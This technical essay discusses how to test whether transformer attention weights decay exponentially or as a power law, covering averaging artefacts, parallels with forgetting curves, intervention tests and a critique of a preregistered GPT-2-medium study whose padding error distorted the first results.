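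The curve that fits best in these comparisons may still fit poorly. To test this, Clauset and colleagues simulate many data sets from the fitted curve, refit the curve to each one, and count how often the simulated data are further from their own best fit than the real data are from theirs. They reject the curve if this happens in 10% of cases or fewer, and they recommend about 2,500 simulations to estimate that percentage to within one point. The same test for attention would involve computing each document's deviation from the mean profile, adding a random draw of these deviations to the fitted curve, and refitting. This would preserve the correlations between attention at different distances.

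### How exponential heads average to a power law

If two heads decay exponentially at different rates, their average becomes close to exponential at long distances, where the faster-decaying head contributes almost nothing. With many heads and a wide enough spread of rates, this may not happen within the measured range.

Let each head decay as $e^{-\rho d}$ from a weight of 1 at distance 0, and let the rates ρ follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family for positive numbers, with shape *a* and mean *a*/*b*. The average over heads is

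$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\rho d}\, \frac{b^a \rho^{a-1} e^{-b\rho}}{\Gamma(a)}\, d\rho = \frac{b^a}{(b+d)^a} = \left(1 + \frac{d}{b}\right)^{-a}$$

In the middle step, the two exponentials combine into $e^{-(b+d)\rho}$, which leaves another gamma integral with *b* + *d* in place of *b*. At distances much larger than *b*, the result is a power law with exponent *a*, even though no head follows one. The result is also the formula Zhang reached from an analogy with gravity, so a good fit to it can't distinguish the two explanations.

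With *a* = 1 and *b* = 10, the mean rate is 0.1. At distance 100, an exponential with that rate has fallen to 0.00005, while the average is still 0.09. By then the fast heads have decayed to almost nothing, and the remaining weight comes from the slow ones. The average's rate of decline at distance *d* is *a*/(*b* + *d*), which falls from 0.1 at the start to 0.01 at distance 90.

Murre and Chessa (2011), in *Power laws from individual differences in learning and forgetting*, prove this result for people who learn at different rates. They also show that only the gamma distribution gives exactly this curve, and that the average stays exponential only if all the rates are identical. Rates spread evenly between zero and some maximum, or following half of a normal curve, come close, giving a power-law tail with exponent 1. These distributions all include rates arbitrarily close to zero. If the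 slowest rate is above zero, as it must be among a finite number of decaying heads, the far tail becomes exponential, though perhaps only at distances nobody measured.

Attention needs one change to the formula. The weights of a query sum to 1, so a head that decays slowly has to start low. Far into a long text, a head with a small rate ρ starts at about ρ, not at 1. Averaging $\rho e^{-\rho d}$ over the same gamma distribution gives

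$$\frac{a}{b}\left(1 + \frac{d}{b}\right)^{-(a+1)}$$

which raises the exponent by one. ALiBi's rates, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, correspond to *a* close to zero, and that is why its exponential heads averaged to roughly a power law with exponent 1.

Fitting each head separately removes this artefact but not all others, because a head's profile is still an average over queries and texts. A head might, for example, give all its attention to the most recent full stop. For any one query, the weight is then 1 at one distance and 0 everywhere else, so the shape of the average profile depends only on how the full stops are spaced. If each token has a one-in-ten chance of being a full stop, the profile is 0.1 × 0.9^*d*, which is exactly exponential. If some texts have short sentences and others long ones, the profile is a mixture of exponentials and starts to resemble a power law.

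Averaging the logarithms of exponentially decaying weights, which is the same as taking their geometric mean, gives another exponential. For example, curves with rates 0.5 and 0.05 average to $e^{-0.275d}$. *How averaging individual curves transforms their shape* (2023) analyses the limits of this remedy. For attention, the geometric mean no longer describes how much attention a distance receives, it gives great influence to weights close to zero, and it doesn't preserve the shape of exponentials with different plateaus. It would be useless for the full-stop head, because nearly all the logarithms are enormous negative numbers.

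### The same dispute about human memory

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether forgetting and practice follow exponentials or power laws. Rubin and Wenzel (1996), in *One Hundred Years of Forgetting*, fitted 105 two-parameter functions to 210 published data sets. The best four were a logarithm, a power function, an exponential in the square root of time, and a hyperbola in the square root of time, and they fitted the data almost equally well. The exponential in the square root of time is a stretched exponential with *b* = 0.5, a form that is also a candidate for attention. According to the survey *Memory from nonsense syllables to novels*, many memory researchers still prefer the power function.

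Most of the early evidence came from averages over people. Anderson and Tweney argued that individuals might forget exponentially and that arithmetic averaging produced the power law. In Murre and Chessa's simulations, each artificial learner followed a noise-free exponential over 20 learning episodes, with rates drawn from a gamma distribution. With more than a few learners, a power function fitted the average better than an exponential, though both had high R² throughout. They left out sampling noise, which they say tends to produce more spurious power laws.

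Combining data across people can also obscure an exponential in real data. *On the time course of short-term forgetting* reports an experiment on the sense of balance in which the power function's error was on average 31% larger than the exponential's when each person's data were fitted separately. The difference was negligible when a single curve was fitted to all 921 data points. The same article describes an analysis by Heathcote and colleagues of 475 people in 24 skill-learning experiments, where the exponential fitted better in more than 80% of individual cases but the power function fitted the averages better. *Refining the Law of Practice* treats the power law of practice as an averaging artefact on such grounds, and fits all participants together in a hierarchical model, in which each person has separate parameters but the estimates influence one another.

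However, the averaging argument shows only that a power-law average is compatible with exponential curves for individuals, not that the individual curves are exponential. In *Genuine power curves in forgetting*, Wixted and Ebbesen (1997) responded to Anderson and Tweney by analysing forgetting person by person. They accept the warning about averages but maintain that the power curves are real. *A Power-Law Model of Psychological Memory Strength in Short- and Long-Term Recognition* also finds a power function of the lag between study and test, in a model that accounts for individual data. So there is individual-level evidence on both sides, and the result may depend on the task and on what researchers measure.

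Averaging can also produce a smooth curve from data that don't follow one. The Psychonomic Society's *Power Steps to Perfection* describes group learning curves that closely follow a power law, although the individual records look considerably different. Kornell and Bjork (2025), in *Why Empirical Forgetting Curves Deviate from Actual Forgetting Rates*, point out that recall depends on whether a memory's strength exceeds a threshold, so the percentage of items recalled can follow a curve even when each item's strength declines linearly. Softmax also changes the shape of a decline in attention scores, so a claim about shape has to specify whether it describes the scores or the attention weights.

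### What carries over from the advice on power laws

Clauset and colleagues wrote the standard guide to recognising power laws, and researchers often cite it when a log-log plot looks straight. The guide covers probability distributions, which describe how often cities, earthquakes or word frequencies of a given size occur in a sample of independent observations. An attention profile is instead a measured average at each distance. One query's weights sum to 1, but they aren't counts, so they don't provide the number of observations that the guide's recommended estimator and its error formula both need.

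Part of the criticism of straight-line fits also applies only to samples of random values. In a test with 10,000 random values from a power law with exponent 2.5, a line fitted to the logged histogram gave an exponent of about 1.5, while maximum likelihood, which picks the exponent that makes the sample most probable, gave 2.5. *Problems with Fitting to the Power-Law Distribution* also finds log-log fits inaccurate. Much of the error in the test comes from values that occur only once or twice. Every distance in an attention profile can have thousands of measurements, so a fit to logged weights doesn't necessarily have the same bias.

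The reasoning about rival curves does apply to learned attention. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values each from a power law, an exponential and a log-normal distribution, and all three looked roughly straight on a log-log plot. They also examined 24 real data sets that people had described as following power laws. They rated the support for a power law "good" only for word frequencies, where the power law fitted and none of the alternatives was plausible. For many of the other data sets, the power law was acceptable, but so was at least one alternative.

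### A procedure, and what to report without a winner

For a test of a predicted exponential, these points combine into the following order of work:

1. Before looking at the profile, write down the candidate curves, the range and spacing of distances, the scale of the fit, whether the curves may have a plateau, and what will count as a win. Lu did part of this for GPT-2-medium, with AIC as the judge.
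2. Include the derived curve with its rate fixed, so that only the starting height is free, alongside an exponential with a free rate.
3. Compute both ratio checks for each head, within a narrow range of query positions, and look at single texts as well as the average.
4. Compare the curves on held-out documents, and repeat the comparison on resampled documents.
5. Extrapolate to the distances set aside.
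6. Simulate from the winner to find out whether its remaining errors are larger than noise would produce.

If the exponential fits best, the next question is whether its decay rate matches the predicted one. For a Mess3 model with *x* = 0.15, an interval of 0.53 to 0.58 for the decay factor would support the derived value of 0.55. An interval of 0.3 to 0.8 would also contain 0.55, but along with most of the competing predictions. With very large samples, an estimate of 0.552 ± 0.001 can differ significantly from 0.55 and still be a close match. A tolerance set in advance, such as 0.02 either way, deals with both cases.

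Often no curve will clearly win, because two are tied, the best fit changes with the range of distances, or all of them fail the extrapolation. The researcher can then publish the profile itself, with intervals from resampled documents, and say which curves it excludes. The finding can still be definite, such as "slower than any single exponential between distances 4 and 64, and faster than any power law beyond 16." The distances at which the weight falls to a half and a tenth of its starting value describe the decline without assuming a curve, and the decay factor at a few distances shows how it changes. Clauset and colleagues note that an engineer planning for rare large events may need to know only that the tail is heavy. The same may be true of an engineer choosing how far back a model should store tokens. But someone testing a derivation that predicts an exponential with a specific rate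 needs more, because a tie with a stretched exponential leaves the prediction unconfirmed.

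## Testing whether the model's output depends on the predicted curve

An exponential may fit a head's attention weights better than the other curves on held-out documents, and the fitted rate may match the derived one. The model might still work equally well with a different curve, or work badly if someone replaced the head's weights with the fitted curve. To find out, a researcher has to change the weights and see how this affects the predictions.

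### What a good fit leaves out

Curve fitting mainly penalises large deviations from the curve, but a model's predictions may depend on small or rare ones. For example, a head's attention might fall exponentially, with a decay length of 24 tokens, in 99 queries out of 100, and in the other query give half its attention to an earlier occurrence of the current word, which is equally likely to be at any distance from 1 to 100 tokens back. In the average profile, attention to the earlier occurrence adds only 0.00005 at each distance, which is less than 3% of the profile's value at any distance up to 72, so an exponential would fit almost perfectly. Yet the head may contribute to the model's predictions only by finding that earlier occurrence, and so what followed it.

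An attention weight also affects the output only through the value output vector it multiplies. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* measured attention weights and the lengths of these vectors in BERT, a language model that reads text in both directions, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Vector length typically varied by 22% around a head's mean. For the separator token that marks the end of a passage, weight and length had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the two largely cancelled, and the token could receive a lot of attention while adding almost nothing to the head's output. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06, but frequent words had shorter vectors, while their attention weights were hardly related to frequency.

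The same paper then used a translation model to test which measure is more informative. It matched each word with the source word that had either the largest weight or the longest weighted vector, and compared these matches with matches made by people. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with weights alone and 25.0% with weighted vectors.

A value-weighted profile, the mean of attention weight times value-vector length at each distance, is worth plotting beside the ordinary profile because the two can differ in shape. In the Qwen model studied in *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, the oscillation around 1/*t* is about 30% for first-layer attention and larger for the prompt's trace in the model's state. The paper suggests, without proof, that the second oscillation is larger because the value vectors also carry information about position.

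Length can also be misleading because it includes the part that all the value output vectors share. A query's weights sum to 1, so this part reaches the query in full, whatever the weights are. For example, if two tokens have the vectors (5, 1) and (5, −1), equal weights give (5, 0), and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give (5, 0.8). Each token's vector has a length of about 5.1, but nearly all of that comes from the shared 5, which the attention curve can't affect. Subtracting the average vector before measuring lengths removes the shared part, but what remains may still lie in a direction that no later layer uses.

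### Overwriting the weights

A substitution test avoids these problems because it keeps the model's own vectors and everything that comes after them. The researcher runs the model normally, except that in one head the predicted curve replaces the weights that the softmax produced. For an exponential with decay factor ζ, the new weights are

$$\tilde A_{i,j} = \frac{\zeta^{\,i-j}}{\sum_{j' \le i} \zeta^{\,i-j'}}$$

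The denominator makes each row sum to 1. With ζ = 0.55, the fourth token gives a weight of 0.50 to itself and 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08 to the three tokens before it, nearest first. The test measures the change in loss, the model's average prediction error per token, on texts not used to choose the curve.

For the Mess3 models, this formula doesn't quite match the derived pattern, which fixes the decay down each column rather than along each row. A faithful substitution keeps the learned first-step weight of each source, multiplies it by 0.55 for every further query, and assigns the remainder of each row to the diagonal, so the rows sum to 1 without renormalisation. Equalising the first-step weights would break their predicted relation to the lengths of the value output vectors.

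In a language model, the substitution should leave the attention sink's share of the weight in place and distribute only the rest along the predicted curve. If a sink at the first token holds 60% of a head's attention and has a short value vector, spreading all the weight along an exponential makes the contribution of ordinary tokens 2.5 times as large. The loss would then rise even if the curve were right for those tokens.

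The rise in loss after a substitution is hard to interpret by itself, so the test needs several replacements. Here are invented losses for two heads:

| Weights used | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| The head's own average profile | 3.01 | 3.18 |
| Predicted exponential | 3.19 | 3.19 |
| Power law with the same mean distance | 3.05 | 3.26 |
| Uniform | 3.40 | 3.40 |

Replacing the original attention weights with the predicted exponential worsens performance by 0.19 in both heads, but for different reasons. The average profile has the head's true shape but is the same for every text, so replacing the original weights with it measures the effect of ignoring content. For head A, this replacement worsens performance by 0.01, and moving from the average profile to the exponential adds another 0.18, so the predicted curve is wrong. For head B, the exponential does nearly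 as well as the average profile, so almost all the damage comes from ignoring content. Without the average profile, a researcher would have rejected the exponential for both heads.

Replacing the head's attention weights with uniform ones tests whether distance matters for the head at all. If this doesn't hurt the model's performance, the exponential probably won't either, and its success would mean little. Removing the head's output entirely tests whether the model depends on the head. If it doesn't, any substituted weights will pass the test.

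Comparing the predicted curve with a rival that has the same mean distance tests whether the model depends on the curve's shape or only on its reach. An exponential with a decay length of 24 tokens has a mean distance of about 24.5, counting from distance 1. Over 512 tokens, a power law with exponent 1.39 has the same mean, but it puts half its weight on the nearest 3 tokens, while the exponential spreads that half over the nearest 17. If both curves give the same loss, the model depends only on roughly how far back the head attends. If the exponential gives a lower loss, its shape matters, although the difference could come mostly from the previous token, which gets 34% of the weight under the power law and 4% under the exponential. Testing exponentials with the wrong decay rate is also useful. If the predicted decay factor is 0.55, the loss should be lowest near 0.55 and rise on both sides.

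Full substitution may also give later layers inputs unlike those in training. The researcher can reduce this risk by mixing the two sets of weights, starting with, say, 90% original and 10% predicted, and increasing the predicted share in steps. The weights in every mixture still sum to 1. If the loss stays level up to full substitution, that is good evidence for the curve. A loss that rises at the first step suggests that the model depends on the difference between the original and predicted weights.

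### What earlier studies replaced

*Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation* (You, Sun and Iyyer, 2020) replaced the learned attention weights within each sentence with a fixed bell curve. One head centred the curve on the current token, another on a neighbour. The weights were 0.40 at the centre, 0.24 for each token beside it and 0.054 for each token two away, so they fell by a growing proportion with each step, unlike an exponential. On a small English-German dataset, the BLEU translation score (higher is better) was 30.3 with the fixed curve and 30.0 with learned attention. On a larger English-French dataset, it was 39.1 with the fixed curve and 40.3 with learned attention. When they also fixed the attention that connects the translation to the source sentence, the small-dataset score fell to 21.1.

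However, they trained their models with the bell curve from the beginning, so all the other parameters could adapt to it. The experiment shows that translation is possible with a fixed local curve, not that a model with learned attention depends on one. Its shape didn't seem to matter much either, since other widths made no significant difference in preliminary tests. (They also cut the curve off at the ends of a sentence without renormalising. A model trained that way can compensate for the missing weight, but an overwritten model can't.)

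In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which had already been trained with ordinary attention. They averaged each head's attention weights over many texts and used that constant table for every input. They then trained a small classifier on the frozen model's internal vectors. Averaged over six tasks, scores fell by 8% when every head was constant. Replacing half the heads, starting with those that seemed to depend least on the input, usually made little difference.

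They also tried constant weights that didn't come from the model. These are the scores for the smaller RoBERTa on three of the tasks:

| Weights used | Finding names | Sentiment | Grammaticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| Each head's own average | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| One decaying curve for all heads | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.08 |
| Each token attends only to itself | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.04 |
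| Attention removed | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

The decaying curve follows the series 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. It was much better than removing attention for finding names, but it recovered only part of what the heads' own averages preserved. For sentiment and grammaticality, it was no better than removing attention. A decline with distance was therefore a poor summary of these heads, even though about 90% of the averages favoured the current token and its neighbours. Part of the reason may be that about 40% of the averages put most of their weight on special tokens, which a curve in distance can't reproduce. The experiment also used the same curve for every head, so it doesn't show how well a separate curve fitted to each head would have done.

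The 8% probably understates how much the models depended on the content of each text, because the researchers trained a new classifier for each version. Constant attention did more damage on the models' original task of guessing hidden words, raising log perplexity by 1 to 1.5 from about 2. Hassid and colleagues attribute this to the models' specialisation in that task, not to a greater need for attention, and ELECTRA, which had a different training task, lost only 0.44. But the training task is the relevant one for testing a derived curve, because the curve is derived from what the model needs in order to predict. The researchers also found that better models lost more, so their results may not carry over to today's much stronger ones.

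The closest precedent for putting a derived mechanism into a trained network concerns gradient descent, not distance. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out by hand the parameters with which one attention layer without softmax would perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. They then trained a layer of the same kind on simple regression problems, corrected for an arbitrary difference in scale, and averaged its parameters with the derived ones. The averaged layer had the same loss as the trained and derived layers, including on inputs from outside the training range. This is stronger evidence than equal performance that the two layers work the same way, because averaging two networks that solve a problem in different ways can easily produce one that solves it badly. With five layers, averaging after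 the same simple correction raised the loss.

Some recent work intervenes on attention in language models, such as Dangal and Shakya's function-word experiment. Lu cut off attention beyond three fitted decay lengths in GPT-2-medium, which raised perplexity by 96%. But I know of no published study that overwrites a trained head with a derived exponential, though one may exist, given how much has appeared on the subject in 2025 and 2026. Piotrowski and colleagues compare the predicted weights and vectors with the learned ones. Their evidence that the output depends on them is that two-head models perform better above *x* = 1/3.

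The test would take little compute in their models, but the effects would be small. At *x* = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the lowest achievable loss is 1.0986 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for a predictor that has seen no tokens, 1.0911 for one that knows the last token, and 1.0894 for one that knows the last two. The decay curve therefore contributes only a few thousandths of a nat, and on sampled text, noise could easily hide a failure of the curve. A researcher can detect much smaller differences by calculating the expected loss exactly, with every possible sequence weighted by its true probability. At *x* = 0.05, where the process loses information about its past more slowly, knowing the second-last token reduces the loss by 0.0094 nats, over five times as much as at *x* = 0.15.

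### Cutting off the tail

A cut-off test keeps the learned weights up to some distance and removes the rest. It is easier than a full substitution and directly relevant to a practical use of exponential decay, discarding old tokens to save memory. For an exponential with decay length *L*, the share of the weight beyond distance *c* is $e^{-c/L}$. At three decay lengths this is $e^{-3}$, or about 5%, regardless of the decay length or the length of the text.

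For a curve proportional to 1/*d* over *N* tokens, the share is

$$1 - \frac{H_c}{H_N}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n$$

With a decay length of 24 and a text of 512 tokens, the cut-off removes the following shares:

| Cut-off distance | 24 | 48 | 72 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 37% | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| 1/*d* | 45% | 35% | 29% | 25% |

A cut at 72 tokens removes almost six times as much weight from the 1/*d* curve as from the exponential. Moving the cut further out quickly makes the exponential's loss negligible but only slightly reduces the 1/*d* curve's. The gap is wider in longer texts. In a text of 4,096 tokens, a cut at 72 removes 45% of the 1/*d* curve's weight but still only 5% of the exponential's.

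Removing distant tokens before the softmax also increases the remaining weights, by 5% for the exponential and by 40% for the 1/*d* curve. Setting the distant weights to zero after the softmax leaves the near weights unchanged but makes the head's output smaller. Running the test both ways shows whether the loss depends on the missing tokens or on the rescaling. The arithmetic also holds only if there is no attention sink. If the first token holds half the attention, a cut that includes it removes at least half the weight from every later query, so the test has to keep that token.

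A large rise in loss shows that the model needs the discarded tokens, but it doesn't show that the curve isn't exponential. The 5% of attention in the tail may fall on tokens with long value output vectors, or it may be an average over many queries that don't depend on distant tokens and a few that depend on them heavily. Cutting the tail in every layer at once also adds up many small errors.

A small rise is ambiguous in another way, because the model might tolerate the cut even if it normally gets distant information directly. Information can also travel through intermediate tokens, and 24 layers that each reach back 72 tokens could in principle carry it across 1,728 tokens. Nor does a small rise distinguish an exponential from the many other curves that have little weight beyond any given distance. The cut-off test is most useful for checking the tail, alongside a substitution that tests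 the whole curve.

### Splitting the score

The attention weights mix the effects of position and content, but the raw scores allow a researcher to separate them. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, average a layer's vectors at each position over thousands of texts. After subtracting the overall mean, they call the result the position part, *p*, and everything else is the content part, *c*. If *W* combines the head's query and key matrices and the usual scaling, and the overall mean is left aside, the score splits into four terms:

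$$s_{i,j} = p_i W p_j^\top + p_i W c_j^\top + c_i W p_j^\top + c_i W c_j^\top$$

The first term depends only on the two positions. If position alone produces an exponential with decay length *L*, this term must be a straight line in distance:

$$p_i W p_j^\top = g_i - \frac{i-j}{L}$$

The amount $g_i$ is the same for every key, so it cancels in the softmax. For a Mess3 model, the slope should be ln(1 − 3*x*).

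A simpler check, which requires no fitting, is to track the difference between two keys' scores as the query moves on. Under exponential decay, this difference stays constant. Under a power law with exponent 1, it shrinks. Keys one and two tokens back differ by ln 2, or 0.69, but ten tokens later the same two keys differ by only 0.09. The difference also stays constant for the derived Mess3 pattern, even though its starting heights are unequal, because every source's weight falls by the same factor.

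The other three terms show how well the exponential describes the head's attention. If the third is large, for instance, the decay rate changes with the content of the current token, so no single curve describes the head.

Song and Zhong found that the position parts in GPT-2 trace a smooth spiral through roughly a dozen dimensions. In more than 43% of the model's heads, the position-position term was highest at the query's own position for over 80% of positions. They argue that smoothness explains why attention concentrates on nearby tokens, since positions close to the peak must have similar scores. This would explain a decline with distance, but the decline needn't be linear. In heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token, the content-content term determined the pattern instead. The position parts also had visible jumps in a small transformer that they trained on addition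 problems.

The method has limits. The content part contains whatever the averages miss, including interactions between position and text, and the researchers say that this remainder is not negligible. The method also suits GPT-2, which adds position vectors to its tokens, better than models with RoPE. By one measure of their size relative to the whole vectors, the position parts scored 0.07 to 0.21 in Llama 2 and 0.76 to 0.84 in GPT-2. RoPE supplies position later, when it rotates the queries and keys, so the position term is a sum of cosines of the distance. Such a sum can approximate a straight line only over a limited range. For example, the cosine from a pair that turns by 0.01 radians per token stays within 5% of a straight line for about 55 tokens on either side of a quarter turn.

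Splitting the score also allows a better substitution for heads that respond to content. The researcher replaces only the first term with the predicted line, leaves the other three unchanged and lets the softmax compute the weights. If the loss stays the same, the line adequately describes what position contributes, even in a head like B, where overwriting all the weights would have failed. In the first layer of a Mess3 model, each input is a token vector plus a position vector, so the first term is, apart from any normalisation, a ten-by-ten table that the researcher can read directly from the parameters.

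## A pre-registered test of exponential decay in GPT-2-medium

Lu's preprint of September 2026 takes several of these steps with GPT-2-medium, a pretrained language model with 24 layers of 16 heads. Before collecting any data, Lu recorded the prediction that attention would decay exponentially with distance. Lu then compared the exponential with two rival curves in every head, and measured how much worse the model's predictions became when attention was limited to tokens within a few decay lengths. The exponential lost the comparison, and Lu had to correct the first account of what fit better because most of the data turned out to be padding.

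Claude Opus 4.7, a language model made by Anthropic, did nearly all of the work as an AI agent, with occasional human direction. It surveyed the literature, wrote the predictions and the code, ran the experiments, and judged whether its own predictions held. The test covered one of five ideas from solid-state physics that the agent tried over three months as ways to compress language models.

### An analogy with insulators

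The prediction comes from a principle about electrons called nearsightedness. *Nearsightedness of Electronic Matter* defines a range for it: the smallest distance beyond which no disturbance, however strong, can change the electron density at a given point by more than a chosen amount, Δ*n*. For one-dimensional materials, *Nearsightedness of Electronic Matter in One Dimension* derives the range when Δ*n* is very small:

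$$R_{\text{insulator}} \approx \frac{1}{2q} \ln \frac{\tilde n}{\Delta n}, \qquad R_{\text{metal}} \approx \frac{1}{\Delta n}$$

Here *q* is the exponential decay rate of the insulator's density matrix, which relates pairs of points in the material, and *ñ* is a constant. Ten times more accuracy requires a fixed extra distance in an insulator but ten times the distance in a metal. Exponential and power-law decay differ in the same way.

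Lu compared attention between tokens to this relation between points, and predicted that most heads would behave like insulators. If so, a model could ignore tokens more than a few decay lengths away with little loss, which made the idea relevant to a study of compression.

The analogy with insulators is a weaker starting point than a derivation. In the physics, *q* follows from the structure of the material, and in the Mess3 theory, the factor 1 − 3*x* follows from the source of the training data. The analogy gives no similar way to derive the decay length for English text, so Lu had to guess, and registered a range of 24 to 96 tokens for the middle layer. After 50 tokens, an exponential with a decay length of 24 tokens keeps 12% of its weight, while one with a decay length of 96 keeps 59%. The analogy also gives no way to predict how the decay rate should change when the training data changes.

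A success would therefore not have explained why GPT-2 behaves like an insulator. The failure is evidence against the comparison to an insulator, but not against the theory of Piotrowski and colleagues, because that theory makes no predictions about English until someone describes the hidden process that produces it.

### What Lu registered

Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, describe pre-registration as declaring an analysis plan before carrying it out. They worry that researchers will make choices after seeing how each option turns out. In their example, the same social-media data give an accuracy near 100% for predicting whether a post will get at least ten re-posts, but an R² of only about 35% for predicting the number of re-posts. A researcher who tried both could publish only the first result.

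An attention profile offers at least as many choices, including the layer, the range of distances and the list of rival curves. Lu's agent committed its plan to a code repository, where a timestamp shows that it came before the data. Besides the decay length, the agent predicted that:

- the exponential would have the lowest AIC at the median layer, layer 12, with an R² between 0.70 and 0.85;
- the exponential would win in 65–85% of all heads;
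- discarding attention beyond three decay lengths would raise perplexity by 0.5–2%.

The plan also set conditions for abandoning the idea. One was that the power law fit better than exponential decay at the median layer, and another was that perplexity rose by more than 5%.

For each of the model's 384 heads, the agent averaged the attention weights at distances from 1 to 128 tokens, fitted an exponential, a power law and a stretched exponential by least squares, and used AIC to select the best fit.

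### A power law made of padding

In the first results, the power law won in 15 of the 16 heads at the median layer and in 71.4% of heads overall. The exponential won in two of the 384 heads. In the first draft, Lu concluded that attention in GPT-2-medium follows a power law and compared it to matter at a critical point, where physicists find power laws.

The texts were much shorter than the analysis assumed. The agent had taken 16 documents, copied each one to make 32 rows, and padded every row to 512 positions. On average, only 16% of the positions held real tokens, and the averages included the rest. (The copies didn't help either, since a second identical row contains no new information.)

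Padding affects the far end of a profile most. The table shows how many pairs of positions a row with 82 real tokens, the average, supplies at each distance.

| Distance | 1 | 10 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of real tokens | 81 | 72 | 42 | 2 | 0 |
| All pairs in the row | 511 | 502 | 472 | 432 | 412 |
| Share that is real | 16% | 14% | 9% | 0.5% | 0% |

Beyond distance 81, every pair in this row involves padding. Longer documents supply some real pairs at those distances, but the tail, where an exponential and a power law differ most, still came mostly from padding.

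Errors of this kind are easy to make. In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) note that a widely used software library treats padding as real input if the programmer forgets to supply an attention mask. They made this mistake on purpose in ten models, putting up to 128 padding tokens before each prompt. In three of the models, answer quality dropped sharply with four or more padding tokens.

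If the padding comes after the text, the causal mask keeps it from changing the text's own attention weights, so a researcher can correct the average by dropping the padded positions. Unmasked padding before the text does change those weights, so the researcher has to run the model again.

### Why the safeguards missed it

Pre-registration fixed the question, the rival curves and the conditions for failure. It couldn't show that the rows were mostly empty, because the plan assumed the data was usable. Two other plans in the same programme called for a million tokens from a collection that held about 250,000. One had been through two rounds of outside review, but nobody noticed the shortfall until the agent tried to load the data.

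Counting the real tokens in each row before registering would not have broken the rules of pre-registration. Hofman and colleagues expect researchers to check a data set for missing or wrongly coded values before they register anything, and to examine the relations under study only after registering.

Lu's programme accepts a result only if it exceeds the noise, meaning the variation between repeated runs or resampled data, by three standard deviations. This requirement did not help either, because every repetition contained the same padding and the error therefore added nothing to the measured noise.

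The same problem made a second registered prediction look well supported. Lu expected layers with more stretched-exponential heads to have higher activation entropy, a measure of how many directions a layer's internal vectors spread over. The correlation across layers was 0.523, above the required 0.40, and the registered significance test gave a *t* value of 177.6. Without the padded positions, the correlation falls to 0.047. A more cautious test had given only 2.66 standard deviations, because it treated the layers as the sample and so compared the effect with variation between layers instead of between repetitions.

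### The corrected fits

Here are both sets of results beside the predictions. The R² values are for the median layer.

| | Registered | With padding | Without padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², exponential | 0.70–0.85 | 0.359 | 0.629 |
| R², power law | – | 0.739 | 0.160 |
| R², stretched exponential | – | 0.801 | 0.925 |
| Median-layer heads won by the power law | – | 15 of 16 | 4 of 16 |
| All heads won by the exponential | 65–85% | 0.5% | about 0.5% |
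| All heads won by the power law | – | 71.4% | 34.9% |
| All heads won by the stretched exponential | – | 28.1% | 64.6% |

The stretched exponential now fits best for the other 12 heads at the median layer, and the exponential still fits best for none. But the exponential's R² is much closer to the registered range than it first appeared, and the power law, which was nearly tied before, now fits worst.

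The two columns differ in more than the padding. For the corrected R² values and the median-layer winners, Lu used only the four documents with at least 120 tokens, and distances up to 113. If a document has exactly 120 tokens, only seven pairs of positions are 113 tokens apart, so four such documents supply 28 weights at that distance. Resampling by document can't measure the uncertainty well, because four documents give only 35 distinct resamples. Four other documents might give a different winner in several heads.

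The stretched exponential nevertheless fits much better than the exponential. For a single profile with 113 distances, R² values of 0.925 for the stretched exponential and 0.629 for the exponential put the stretched exponential about 179 AIC points ahead. The lead is still about 20 points if neighbouring distances are so strongly related that only 14 of them count as independent.

The power law's 0.160 is harder to accept. A power law fitted to an exact exponential with a decay length of 30 tokens, over the same 113 distances, reaches an R² of about 0.74 on the raw weights and 0.80 on the logged ones. A stretched exponential with *b* below 1 is closer in shape to a power law, so the power law should fit it even better. Failed fits in a few heads could have lowered the figure. Alternatively, attention in some heads may stay level at first and then drop with distance, which a stretched exponential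 can match only with *b* above 1. Lu's physical interpretation depends on *b* being below 1, as it is when disordered materials such as glasses relax. The fitted values of *b* for each head would show which explanation is right.

### Figures that the correction did not reach

Lu's preprint discloses the padding and shows the old and new numbers side by side in its main table, but other passages still use the old ones. A caption assigns 15 of 16 heads to the power law, the summary of findings repeats that count, and a ranking of possible physical explanations cites the power law's 71% share and the uncorrected R² values. The conclusion describes the correlation with activation entropy as the programme's first successful cross-check, then reports a few lines later that it has vanished. A reader who goes straight to one of these passages could draw the wrong conclusion about which curve fits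 best.

The correction also means that only one of the two conditions for abandoning the idea is met. Lu says the power law's win at the median layer met one, but the power law doesn't win there once the padding is removed. The rise in perplexity still meets the other, and the prediction that the exponential would win is still false.

Lu also makes a smaller mistake about AIC, explaining the first result by saying that the power law scored better because it has one parameter and the stretched exponential has two. In the preprint's formulas, each curve also has a starting height, so the counts are two and three. The difference is still one parameter, so this mistake alone doesn't affect the comparison between the two curves.

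A bigger problem with the explanation is that the average R² values can't describe a typical head in which the power law won. For one profile with 128 distances, R² values of 0.739 for the power law and 0.801 for the stretched exponential would put the stretched exponential about 33 AIC points ahead, even after the penalty. Either a few unusual heads produced most of the gap between the averages, or the R² values and the AIC scores came from different calculations.

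### What the cut-off test compared

Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 24 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 24 equally likely tokens. Lu measured perplexity with full attention, with attention restricted to three fitted decay lengths, and with three other restrictions that kept the same total number of weights.

| Weights the model could use | Perplexity |
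|---|---|
| All | 23.71 |
| Those within three decay lengths | 46.47 |
| Same number, the highest weights for each query | 23.68 |
| Same number, in a pattern based on the sparse-attention model BigBird | 162.7 |
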